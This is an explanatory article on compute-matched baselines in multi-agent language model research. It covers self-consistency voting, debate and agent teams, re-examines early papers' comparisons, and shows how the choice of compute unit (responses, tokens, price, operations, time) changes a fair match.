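# Compute-matched baselines and inflated claims in multi-agent language model research

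## What is a compute-matched baseline?

A *compute-matched baseline* is a simpler method that gets the same amount of inference compute (the computation used to run a trained model), in a stated unit, as the method under test. An *agent* is a language model that a program calls with its own prompt and record of the conversation, and several agents may be copies of one model. A *multi-agent system* consists of two or more agents whose outputs the program combines or passes between them. Like most of the many methods that improve a language model's answers without retraining it, these systems run the model more often or for longer. Papers often report that a multi-agent system answers more questions correctly than the model does alone. But the system has also generated far more text, and a single model improves too when it gets more attempts or more room to reason. Giving the baseline the same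 amount of compute controls for this.

### Sampling, reasoning and voting

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token, so one prompt gives essentially one text. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called *temperature* (T) controls how random the draw is by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 squares them, which gives about 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. When T is well above zero, repeated calls with the same prompt give different *responses*,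 where a response is one complete answer from one model call.

The quality of a model's answer depends partly on what the model writes before it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After a prompt whose worked example showed only a bare answer, the model answered 27. After a prompt whose example spelled out its steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called a *chain of thought*. Wei and colleagues note that one advantage is that problems with more steps get more computation. But when they had the model write only a row of dots, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, it did about as well as with no chain of thought. A fair baseline therefore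 needs both the right amount of compute and a sensible way to use it. Many newer models reason at length without any such prompt, and the tokens they use for reasoning before the final answer are called *thinking tokens*.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) combined sampling with chains of thought in a very simple method for using extra compute. The method, *self-consistency*, prompts the model for a chain of thought and independently samples several responses instead of taking the single greedy one. It then ignores the reasoning and takes a *majority vote*, choosing the most common final answer, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. In one of the paper's examples, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between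 the stops. The greedy response subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer of 25, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The vote relies on the hypothesis that correct chains of thought, however varied, should agree on the answer more often than mistaken ones do.

Wang and colleagues independently sampled 40 responses per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. That is a gain of 17.9 percentage points, or about 32 per cent in relative terms. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 responses because accuracy usually levels off quickly. The method needs answers from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters,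 so that a program can count which ones agree. Using it on essays requires a test for whether two essays agree.

### Debate on one word problem

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets agents influence one another's responses through *debate*. In a debate, each agent answers a question, receives the other agents' answers in its prompt, and revises its own. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer. In the paper's example, two agents are asked for the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595.

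A *pass* is one turn in which every agent writes a response. An *exchange* is a pass in which the agents first read the others' earlier responses. In the first pass of this debate, the agents work independently. Agent 1 sets up the algebra wrongly and answers 225, while agent 2 answers 595. The program then gives each agent the other's response and asks for an updated answer. In the second pass, agent 1 adopts agent 2's figure of 140 rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and gets 560, while agent 2 stays at 595. In the third pass, after reading the new responses, both agents answer 595. The debate therefore had three passes and two exchanges. When agents still disagree at the end, Du and colleagues take the majority answer.

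Agent 1 dropped its error after reading what agent 2 wrote, but the transcript can't show that the exchange was necessary. The two agents wrote six responses between them, and agent 2 was right from the start. A majority vote over five or six independent samples from the same model might have rejected the wrong answer, 225, just as well.

Other multi-agent designs use an *orchestrator*, a lead agent that hands out work. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, a review from the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, covers one example, AgentVerse, along with several variants of debate. In AgentVerse, one agent acts as a personnel manager and recruits experts for the task. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *mixture-of-agents*, in which models are arranged in layers and each layer rewrites or merges the previous layer's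 responses. The default version runs six models in each of two layers and one model at the end, for a total of 13 responses per question.

### Counting the responses

Each agent in a debate writes one response per pass, so three agents with three passes write nine responses. The debate is usually compared with one response from one agent, or with a majority vote over three responses, one for each agent. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued early on in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that any method that uses several responses needs a baseline with the same amount of inference compute.

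Responses can be miscounted because papers use the word "round" in two ways. In the conference version of the debate paper, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) compared six independent responses with three agents over two rounds, counting the agents' first, independent pass as a round. Huang and colleagues also ran three agents with two rounds but counted nine responses, because they did not call the independent pass a round. The same description can therefore mean six responses or nine, an ambiguity that counting passes avoids.

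Compute can also be measured in units other than responses. *Generated tokens* count the models' output, and *total tokens* count both input and output. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024), an early call to take budgets into account when judging reasoning strategies, used both queries and tokens. Matching one unit may not match another. On GSM8K, the six-response vote in Du and colleagues' conference paper generated about 660 tokens per question and the debate about 524, not counting the debaters' input.

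### Three claims, three comparisons

Reports of a multi-agent gain tend not to separate three claims: the system scores higher than a single model call, it scores higher than a simpler method using the same compute, and the interaction between agents causes the gain.

A single response from the same model is the right comparison for showing that a system beats one call, provided its prompt is as good as the system's. Reporting this comparison is legitimate, and someone who wants the best accuracy available and has budget to spare may not need to know more. However, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) points out in *PACE*, a framework for evaluating multi-agent systems, it can't separate the effect of communication from that of repeated sampling or longer reasoning.

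A claim that multi-agent debate beats simpler uses of the same compute needs a compute-matched baseline. The two basic alternatives are more samples, such as a majority vote over nine independent responses, and more thinking, such as one long chain of thought with as many tokens as the whole debate. In both, no line of reasoning takes in text from another, and a fixed rule such as the majority vote produces the final answer. If the debating team mixes different models, the vote should be a *roster vote*, which is a majority vote over independent responses from the same mix of models. Otherwise, a team that contains one strong model could beat nine samples from a weak one, and the gain would be wrongly attributed to debate.

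Exactly equal compute is hard to arrange because responses vary in length, and it is often unnecessary. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a rule that depends on the direction of the result. Supporting a gain requires a baseline that used at least as much compute as the system, while a baseline that used no more is enough to rule a gain out. Suppose a debate that uses nine responses is compared with a vote over three. If the vote ties or wins, the debate has shown no advantage despite using three times as many responses. If the debate wins, it still has to be compared with a vote over nine responses to show a gain at equal compute. Even then, the gain is only over that baseline, because another way of using the budget without communication might have scored higher.

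Suppose one greedy response scores 70 per cent, a vote over three responses (one per agent) scores 76, a vote using as many tokens as the debate scores 80, and the debate itself scores 81. A paper that compares the debate with the single response would report a headline gain of 11 percentage points. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's method divides that gain into 6 points from sampling once per agent, 4 from the rest of the budget, and 1 left over for coordination. This division is an accounting identity and doesn't identify a cause, so the last point is only the amount by which the debate beats the matched vote, for whatever reason.

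To credit that point to the interaction, researchers need an experiment that keeps the agents, the prompts and the number of passes the same and changes only what the agents read. In one control, each agent revises its own response without seeing any others. In another, a placebo used by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the program replaces each message with a response to a different question, cut or repeated to match the original's number of characters. If accuracy doesn't fall under the placebo, the content of the messages didn't cause the gain. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because irrelevant text may distract the agents and make real messages look helpful only by comparison. It is therefore safer to run both controls.

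Success on one of these comparisons does not guarantee success on another. A system can beat the matched vote without any help from interaction, perhaps because its role prompts are better written or because it has a tool that the baseline lacks. Interaction can also help, but less than using the same compute for a vote would. For example, agents may catch one another's errors, so that debate beats the same agents working without communicating, while a plain vote over nine responses does better than either.

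### What depends on the answer

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of a planner, an executor and a critic as a dominant design pattern for complex tasks. Such a team makes two or three model calls at each step where a single agent makes one. An evaluation that gives both sides the same number of attempts at the task therefore lets the team use more compute. The most immediate consequence is that the comparison leaves out running cost, since the operator pays for the additional calls on every task.

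The answer also affects what developers should build. The responses in a vote can all run at the same time, whereas each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one. If the matched vote does as well as the debate, a developer can drop the message passing and use a short loop that samples responses and counts the answers. Voting works only when answers can be counted. Du and colleagues had no voting baseline for one of their tasks, writing biographies of computer scientists, because there is no obvious way to take a majority over biographies. For free-form output, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends generating several independent responses, then using one more call to read them all and write the final answer. That baseline is already a multi-agent system, about the smallest possible, because one call reads the output of others. A more elaborate system should beat it at equal tokens.

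Some multi-agent papers also make scientific claims about interaction between models. Du and colleagues present debate as a "society of minds", after Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. The mixture-of-agents paper asks how to harness the "collective expertise" of several models. It reports that models tend to respond better when they can see other models' responses, even those of weaker models, and calls this "collaborativeness". Scoring higher than a single call is weak evidence for such claims. If tallying the same number of independent responses gives the same accuracy, the result shows that sampling works but doesn't establish collective intelligence.

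## What did the first multi-agent papers compare themselves with?

Most of the multi-agent systems that later studies often revisit date from 2023. Their papers usually used one response from a single agent as the main baseline. A few also included a majority vote, but only Exchange-of-Thought, described below, tested votes of several sizes and reported a price for each method.

Huang and colleagues point out that Du and colleagues tested debate on 100 GSM8K questions and compared it with a vote among three responses, at most half as many as the debate used. Debate still beat a single response when Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 1,319 test questions, scoring about 83 per cent against 76.7 per cent.

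Four more systems followed within the year. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), one agent proposes an answer, a second is instructed to disagree, and a third acts as judge and can end the debate after any pass. Later papers call this system Multi-Persona. In *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), agents with different role prompts debate which of two chatbots gave the better answer to a question. In *Exchange-of-Thought* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), three agents solve a problem separately, then send their reasoning along one of four networks, such as a ring or a star, until all three agree or five passes are over. In *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023), recruited expert agents discuss each task, and an evaluation stage sends the work back if it falls short.

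The table gives one main comparison from each of these four papers. Scores are percentages of correct answers. For ChatEval, an answer is correct if it matches the majority verdict of three human annotators. "Best other baseline" means the best-scoring alternative that used the same model.

| Paper, test and model | Single response | Best other baseline | Multi-agent system | Responses the system writes per question | Test questions |
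|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, counter-intuitive arithmetic, GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 29.5 (self-consistency) | 37.0 | 3 per pass, up to three passes | 200 |
| Chan and colleagues, judging chatbot answers, ChatGPT | 53.8 | 58.7 (FairEval, an earlier single-model method) | 60.0 | 4 | 80 |
| Yin and colleagues, average of six maths sets, GPT-3.5 | 81.7 | 86.6 (vote over 10 responses) | 87.2 to 87.5 | 3 to 15 | 4,076 |
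| Chen and colleagues, HumanEval programming problems, GPT-4 | 83.5 | 87.2 (the same framework with one expert) | 89.0 | at least 3 | 164 |

Every gain is smaller when measured against the best other baseline instead of the single response. The gain falls from 11.0 to 7.5 percentage points for Liang and colleagues, from 6.2 to 1.3 for ChatEval, from 5.8 to 0.9 for the best version of Exchange-of-Thought, and from 5.5 to 1.8 for AgentVerse.

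### What the closer comparisons found

The gain that shrinks least comes from a set of trick questions that Liang and colleagues compiled themselves. In one, a circle rolls once around another circle with three times its radius, and the model has to say how many times the smaller circle revolves. The answer is 4, because the trip around the larger circle adds one revolution to the 3 found by dividing the circumferences. With a single chain of thought, the model answered 3. In the debate, the opposing agent noticed the extra revolution, and the judge sided with it.

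The majority vote in this comparison may have been a weak baseline. The paper doesn't report how many responses were in the vote, and the experiments generally used a temperature of 0. If the vote did too, its responses would have been nearly identical. The vote beat a single chain of thought by only 1.5 points (28.0 against 29.5), which is consistent with that possibility. The debate generated 2.46 times as many tokens as a chain of thought, so a vote over two or three varied responses would have used roughly as many tokens as the debate.

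Liang and colleagues' other main test came closer to an equal budget. It used 1,000 Chinese sentences that a literal translation gets wrong, such as one that comes out as "eat up an enemy division" when it means to destroy one. One baseline sampled four translations and used an automatic quality estimator to choose among them. The debate usually ended after a single pass of three responses, so it used about as many as the baseline. On sentences with ambiguous words, human raters gave plain GPT-3.5 an average of 3.14 out of 5, the best of four samples 3.16, and the debate 3.78. The debate clearly won, but the estimator may have passed over good translations among the four. Liang and colleagues brought in human raters because automatic metrics hardly register a difference of one or two words, and the estimator was itself an automatic metric.

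Of these early papers, Exchange-of-Thought, by Yin and colleagues, had the strongest voting baseline. Over the six maths datasets, votes over 3, 5 and 10 responses averaged 84.3, 85.5 and 86.6 per cent. The paper's own method averaged 0.6 to 0.9 points more than the ten-response vote, depending on which of four communication networks it used. Most of that lead comes from AQuA, a set of 254 multiple-choice algebra problems. The ring network scored 70.9 per cent on AQuA against 66.4 for the ten-response vote, which accounts for about four-fifths of the difference between their averages. On GSM8K, a ten-response vote whose prompt contained more elaborate worked examples scored 89.2 per cent, slightly above all four networks.

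The case for Exchange-of-Thought therefore rests more on price than on accuracy. At OpenAI's rates for input and output tokens, Yin and colleagues found that on GSM8K it cost 20 per cent less than a five-response vote and scored about 3 points higher. It is cheap because the agents stop as soon as all three agree, which can happen in the first pass, when they answer independently. But a vote could also stop early, by sampling three responses and drawing more only if they disagree. Yin and colleagues did not test such a baseline, so the saving may come mostly from the stopping rule rather than the exchange.

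Chen and colleagues included a control that most of the early papers lack. Besides a plain chain of thought, they ran the whole AgentVerse framework, including its recruitment and evaluation stages, with only one expert in the discussion. On HumanEval with GPT-4, the group scored 5.5 points higher than a chain of thought, and the single expert scored 3.7 points higher. With GPT-3.5, a chain of thought scored 73.8, the single expert 74.4 and the group 75.6, so the additional experts contributed 1.2 of the 1.8 points gained. On MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school maths problems, the single expert outscored the group by 0.8 points with GPT-4 and 1.6 with GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues traced roughly a tenth of the errors on MGSM to a GPT-3.5 agent that abandoned a correct answer after wrong feedback from another agent. They did not see this with GPT-4.

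ChatEval was more accurate than a single agent only when its agents had different role prompts. When Chan and colleagues gave both agents the same role description, accuracy was 53.8 per cent, the same as the single agent's, although the agents still wrote four responses. They concluded that diverse roles are essential. More text alone was not enough, at least at the temperature of 0 that they used. They did not test whether the agents had to talk, which would have required agents with different roles to judge the answers independently and then vote. The order of speaking also mattered. In a team of three, agents that took turns reached 60 per cent, while agents that spoke simultaneously reached 55 per cent, one more correct answer than the single agent.

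ChatEval's second test shows how much the choice of baseline can change the size of a claim. Chan and colleagues had agents score chatbot replies for qualities such as coherence and naturalness, and measured how well the scores correlated with human ones. With GPT-4, the average correlation was 0.684, against 0.588 for G-EVAL, an earlier single-model method, which they reported as a relative improvement of 16.3 per cent. But their own single GPT-4 agent reached 0.658. Debate therefore added 0.026 of the 0.096 difference over G-EVAL, and the rest came from whatever made their single-agent setup better than G-EVAL.

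*More Agents Is All You Need*, a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, describes a method that is essentially sampling and voting. Its "agents" are repeated calls to a model, and no call receives another's response. This is self-consistency at a larger scale, so the gains are evidence for the baseline, and it makes little sense to cite them as support for debate or teamwork. The mixture-of-agents system, also from 2024, does pass text between models, but comparing its 13 responses with one answer from one model gives it 13 times the compute budget, not counting the input text each layer processes.

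### Reasons for choosing a simple baseline

A single response is a sensible first comparison for an untried procedure. In early 2023, it wasn't obvious that language models would improve by reading one another's answers. They might have spread their errors instead, as the GPT-3.5 agents in AgentVerse sometimes did. Showing that debate raises accuracy at all was therefore informative, and a weak baseline was enough to show it.

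Some researchers chose a baseline because it had the problem they wanted to solve. Liang and colleagues studied self-reflection, in which one model reviews and revises its own answer. They had noticed that a model that is confident in an answer rarely comes up with a new idea on review, even if the answer is wrong, and they named this fault "Degeneration-of-Thought". They therefore compared debate with self-reflection, which scored 27.5 per cent on the trick questions while generating 1.83 times as many tokens as a chain of thought. To check the proposed mechanism directly, they also measured how much revised translations differed from first attempts, and self-reflection scored 19.3 on this index while debate scored 49.7. This is decent evidence for the narrower claim that an opponent is better than self-review at moving a model away from its first idea, which a comparison with majority voting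 would not have tested.

Yin and colleagues had reason to expect communication to work better than voting. In pilot experiments on three reasoning datasets, at least one sampled response was correct for most of the questions that a majority vote got wrong. A vote discards a correct minority answer, but an agent that reads the reasoning behind it could in principle recognise that it is correct. The argument is good, but it still had to be tested against a large vote, and Yin and colleagues then ran that comparison.

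Other tasks had no obvious voting baseline. Chen and colleagues argued that benchmark scores miss much of what a group contributes, and offered case studies in which AgentVerse advised on a hydrogen storage station in Ohio and wrote a calculator program in Python. The group's calculator had colour-coded buttons, accepted keyboard input and handled errors better than the single expert's. But these are single examples that the researchers selected. A fair baseline would have been one agent told to draft several versions, or to check its draft for usability and error handling.

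The comparisons become a problem when the conclusions go beyond these purposes. Chen and colleagues describe AgentVerse as "a greater-than-the-sum-of-its-parts system", and Chan and colleagues cite research on collective intelligence and cognitive synergy as the intuition behind ChatEval. Scoring higher than a single response does not support such strong claims.

### Running the comparisons again

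Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, reviewed the evidence for five of these methods: the original debate, Multi-Persona, ChatEval, Exchange-of-Thought and AgentVerse. They noted that the papers had few datasets in common and that several used weak baselines. By their account, the original debate and ChatEval papers never compared their methods with plain chain-of-thought prompting, and Liang and colleagues did so only on the trick questions, a dataset that their own paper had introduced and that was not fully public.

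The last criticism is too harsh, because an appendix to the paper by Liang and colleagues compares debate with chain of thought on GSM8K and four other established datasets. Debate scores higher on all five, by between 1.6 and 8.8 points, with 73.8 per cent against 70.2 on GSM8K. But the appendix doesn't include a majority vote, so it is still fair to criticise the paper for reporting one only on its home-made dataset.

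Zhang and colleagues then ran all five methods, using the original code where possible and adjusting the number of passes so that each method made about six calls per question. They tested nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simplest baseline gave a single agent only the problem description. They report that, with GPT-4o-mini, the multi-agent methods beat this baseline in 34 of 45 combinations of method and benchmark. Their table of results shows 32 wins, one tie and 12 losses, six of them for Multi-Persona. Either way, the early papers' gains over bare prompting replicate on a newer model and on benchmarks that most of those papers had not used.

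The same table shows that bare prompting is a weak baseline. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, the single agent scored 65.3 per cent and AgentVerse 80.4. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the single agent's prompt, it scored 80.7 per cent with one call. The added sentence improved the single agent on all nine benchmarks, by 1.2 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by up to 15.4 on MMLU. Most of the multi-agent gains disappeared against this slightly better baseline.

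The original claims of beating a chain of thought held up better for some systems than for others. AgentVerse again beat a chain of thought on HumanEval, by 85.6 to 78.1 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. Exchange-of-Thought had originally beaten it on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues reproduced that with only one of their four models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Yin and colleagues had put worked examples in the prompt, eight of them for GSM8K, while Zhang and colleagues used none. Newer models may also reason in steps without examples, which leaves less for the other agents to add.

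### Prompts, labels and tools

A multi-agent system can also gain an advantage through its prompts. Each additional call adds instructions, and if these include something the first prompt should have contained, the system gets credit for what is really a better description of the task. Huang and colleagues found a clear case when they studied Self-Refine, a method in which one model criticises and rewrites its own output. The task, CommonGen-Hard, is to write a coherent text that uses all of 20 to 30 given concepts, and the score is the share of concepts that appear. In the original study, the score rose from 44.0 for the first draft to 67.0 after revision, using seven calls. But the first prompt did not clearly state that every concept had to be used, while the feedback prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones.

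Huang and colleagues added an instruction to the first prompt telling the model to include all of the concepts, and a single call then scored 81.8. Applying the original revision procedure to these better drafts lowered the score to 75.1. Part of the difference from the published figures comes from the version of GPT-3.5 they used, which scored 53.0 before revision and 61.1 after it with the original prompts. On that same model, the added instruction raised the score by nearly 29 points, while six more calls for revision raised it by about 8.

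Self-Refine involves only one model, but debates and expert teams can have the same problem, since their role descriptions and revision prompts also add instructions. *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (2024) tested this on multi-agent discussion. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that a single agent with a sufficiently detailed description of the problem performed about as well as the discussion methods. They caution that the study covered only three datasets, and that its single-agent method was tuned to those detailed descriptions and is not commonly used. The second reservation limits what the study shows about typical single-agent prompting, but one well-prompted agent is still enough to refute a claim that discussion is necessary. Huang and colleagues recommend the fair policy of putting equal effort into the prompts on both sides.

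Using the correct labels can inflate a result much more. Any method that revises answers needs a rule for when to stop, and some influential studies of self-correction used the answer key. The program compared each answer with the key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. Accuracy can't fall under this rule, because the model never revises a correct answer. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key, allowing up to two revisions. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, and accuracy fell to 74.7 per cent.

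The effect was larger on CommonsenseQA, where GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent with the answer key and fell to 41.8 per cent without it. Reaching 89.7 per cent requires little reasoning. Each question has five options, so after a wrong first answer, a model that guessed among the four untried options would find the right one within two tries half of the time. That would correct half of the 24.2 per cent of answers that were initially wrong and raise accuracy to 87.9 per cent, less than two points below the reported result.

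The studies that Huang and colleagues criticise for this, Reflexion and RCI, also concern one model that revises its own work. The multi-agent systems described above have legitimate stopping rules that don't use the answer key. In Multi-Persona the judge decides when to stop, and in Exchange-of-Thought the agents stop when they agree. Any team with an evaluator or critic could still have the problem, so a reader has to find out where the evaluator's verdict comes from. Huang and colleagues complain that some papers mention their use of labels only in less prominent sections.

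Tools are a more legitimate source of help, because a deployed system can have them too. A program that runs generated code and returns the error messages gives an agent information it could not get by rereading the code, and Huang and colleagues encourage researchers to use such feedback where it exists. The comparison is unfair when only one side gets it. Zhang and colleagues point out that on programming tasks, AgentVerse runs its code and passes the results back to the agents. A plain chain of thought has to submit its first attempt untested. This may well explain why AgentVerse was the only one of the five methods to beat a chain of thought on HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini. Even with this feedback, AgentVerse did worse on MBPP, another set of programming problems, scoring 58.9 per cent against 62.3 for the chain of thought.

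The most dramatic result in the AgentVerse paper comes from ten tasks that Chen and colleagues devised, each requiring at least two tools, such as a search engine and a code interpreter. They compared a group of agents with a single agent running ReAct, a standard method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Both had tools, but the group completed nine tasks and the ReAct agent completed three. In six of its seven failures, the ReAct agent stopped before meeting all the stated requirements. For example, one task was to find the rules of a number puzzle called the 24-point game, write code to solve it and look for similar games, and the ReAct agent left out the similar games. An agent in the group made the same omission at first, but the evaluation stage caught it and sent the work back, so much of the gain probably came from that stage. The single-expert version of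 AgentVerse, which was the control on the other benchmarks, also has an evaluation stage, but Chen and colleagues reported no score for it on these ten tasks.

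## How is compute counted, and what spoils a match?

A debate and a majority vote can use the same compute in one unit and very different amounts in another, mainly because debating agents process more input. Each sample in the vote takes only the question as input, while an agent in a later pass of the debate also has to process what the others wrote. In the example below, the matched vote gets from 9 to 25 samples, depending on how much weight the comparison gives to input.

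### One debate under several budgets

Suppose three agents debate for three passes. The question is 200 tokens long, each response is 300 tokens long, and after the first pass every agent re-reads the question and the whole transcript. The agents write nine responses, or 2,700 tokens. Each agent reads 200 tokens in the first pass, 200 + 900 = 1,100 in the second and 200 + 1,800 = 2,000 in the third, so the three agents read 9,900 tokens in total. Nine independent samples also total 2,700 written tokens, but the model reads only 1,800 tokens to produce them.

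The table shows how many samples a vote can use with the same budget as the debate. Prices are in multiples of the price of one input token.

| Unit held equal | Whole debate | One sample | Samples in the matched vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Generated tokens | 2,700 | 300 | 9 |
| Price, if output costs five times as much as input | 23,400 | 1,700 | 13 |
| Price, if output costs twice as much as input | 15,300 | 800 | 19 |
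| Total tokens | 12,600 | 500 | 25 |

More generally, let there be a agents, p passes, a question of q tokens and responses of r tokens. The debate writes apr tokens. It reads apq + a²rp(p − 1)/2 tokens, where the first term is the question, read once per response, and the second is the growing transcript. If an output token costs w times as much as an input token, the number of samples at equal price is

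N = ap + a²rp(p − 1) / [2(q + wr)]

rounded down. The first term is the number of responses in the debate, and the second is the number of extra samples that the cost of re-reading would buy. Setting w to 1 gives the match on total tokens. As w grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, which gives the match on generated tokens.

The amount of re-reading grows with the square of the number of agents, and roughly with the square of the number of passes. If the debate has six agents instead of three, they write 18 responses, but the vote needs 82 samples to use the same total number of tokens. Showing the agents only the latest responses reduces the re-reading. The agents in the original three-agent debate then read 7,200 tokens, and the vote gets 19 samples at equal total tokens, or 12 at equal price if output costs five times as much as input.

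With prompt caching, a provider can reuse stored intermediate results when a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, and charge less for those tokens. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, output tokens cost five times the normal input price, and all three agents' prompts begin with the same question and transcript. Then only 2,000 of the debate's 9,900 input tokens are new, and matching the debate's price gives the vote 10 samples instead of 13. If each agent's prompt instead begins with its own role description, the agents can't share a cache, and the vote gets 12.

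Caching can considerably change what a run costs. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared one agent with a small team in simulated customer-service conversations. In a test run with one of Google's Gemini models, charging cached input at the full rate would have overstated the single agent's cost by 42 per cent.

The example is fairly close to practice. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared a debate among three agents over three passes with a vote over nine samples, using 23 open-weight models. Averaged over five tasks, the debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the vote, used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long. The ratio for total tokens ranged from 2.3 on arithmetic to 4.1 on writing biographies, compared with 2.8 in the example above. A paper could therefore accurately describe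 the two methods as matched on generated tokens even though the debate used more than three times as many tokens in total.

### Which unit suits which purpose

Responses are the easiest unit to plan with, because a researcher can fix their number before running anything, but they can differ widely in length. *Reasoning in Token Economies* gives the example of a custom strategy meant to produce four responses per query. It appeared to beat self-consistency when the comparison counted queries, but never did so at the same number of tokens. Counting responses usually favours debate, because it ignores the tokens that agents read. It can also favour the vote, because agents who can see an answer sometimes finish sooner. On GSM8K, the debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran generated only 0.84 times as many tokens as the nine-response vote.

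Counting only generated tokens corrects for output length but ignores input, so it also tends to favour debate. It suits a researcher who wants to know whether a fixed amount of generated text is more useful when the agents can see one another's work. Yang and Shi chose this unit because the single agent in their pilot read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, since the program sends the policy and the conversation so far with every call. Matching total tokens would mostly have counted duplicate copies of the same prompts against the team. That is a good reason to leave input out of a test of how the agents work together, but the operator still has to pay for it, so Yang and Shi reported input separately as a cost of deployment.

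Counting total tokens favours the vote, because it treats a token read as equal to a token written. That was natural when some providers charged the same for both, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, though GPT-4 output already cost twice as much as its input. Price is the right unit for someone who buys access to a model, but it makes the result depend on a price list. For the same two transcripts, matching on price can give the vote 13 samples under one provider's prices and 19 under another's, so a comparison that reports only dollars is hard to reuse after prices change.

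Counting arithmetic operations is useful when the models differ in size. A standard estimate is two operations per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports token and operation totals that work out to about 140 billion operations per token for a 70-billion-parameter model and 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model therefore uses nearly nine times as many operations per token, a difference that a token count would miss in a team that mixes the two. For copies of one model, counting operations gives almost the same match as counting total tokens, so it also favours the vote.

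Counting only thinking tokens leaves out even more than counting all generated tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) matched single agents and teams on thinking tokens. This unit suits the question of whether reasoning works better in one long chain or several shorter ones. It favours teams, because an agent's answer can serve as a message to the next agent without using any of the budget. When the reasoning is hidden, researchers also have to rely on the provider's count.

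Elapsed time can be measured for a single answer or for a whole job. For someone waiting for one answer, the three passes in the example take as long as writing three responses in a row, or 900 tokens. A vote's samples can all be generated at once, in about a third of that time, so a match on waiting time would allow as many samples as the hardware can run in parallel. It would also allow a single agent a chain of thought of about 900 tokens. Ferreira and colleagues timed whole jobs of 100 problems (40 for the biographies) on a workstation with two graphics cards, which measures how much work the machine gets through. On GSM8K, the debate took 23 minutes and the vote took 18.

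Matching methods by run time can also favour debate. A model reads a prompt's tokens together but writes its output one token at a time, and each step requires moving the model's weights from memory to the processor, so reading is much faster per token than writing. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated run time from the arithmetic and these transfers, then compared methods on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With budgets up to about 20 times that of one chain of thought, the best debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than the best self-consistency vote, and the best mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher.

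This is the most favourable result for multi-agent methods among the studies discussed here, but it should be read with some caution. Each score has a margin of error of about ±3 points. The run times are theoretical, and Wunderlich and colleagues warn that real ones may vary with how a server batches its work. Batching matters a great deal for a vote because a server that generates many independent samples at once can use each transfer of the weights for all of them.

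### The early budget-aware study

*Reasoning in Token Economies* appeared in 2024, when papers on reasoning strategies rarely reported cost. It defined three budgets (queries, total tokens and price) and plotted accuracy against the first two, so readers could compare methods at any budget instead of just one. Its rule for parallel sampling, where a user requests several outputs for one prompt, counts the input once towards the price but each output as a separate query. In the example above, that rule would give the vote 15 samples instead of 13 at the five-to-one price.

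The study covered seven strategies, including self-consistency and debate. In Reflexion, the model reflects on a failed attempt and tries again. Plan and Solve has the model plan first, Least to Most breaks the question into smaller ones, and Progressive Hints feeds earlier answers back to the model as hints. In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes partial solutions, evaluates them and continues with the most promising. The main tests used 100 questions from each of five datasets: three on mathematics, one on everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

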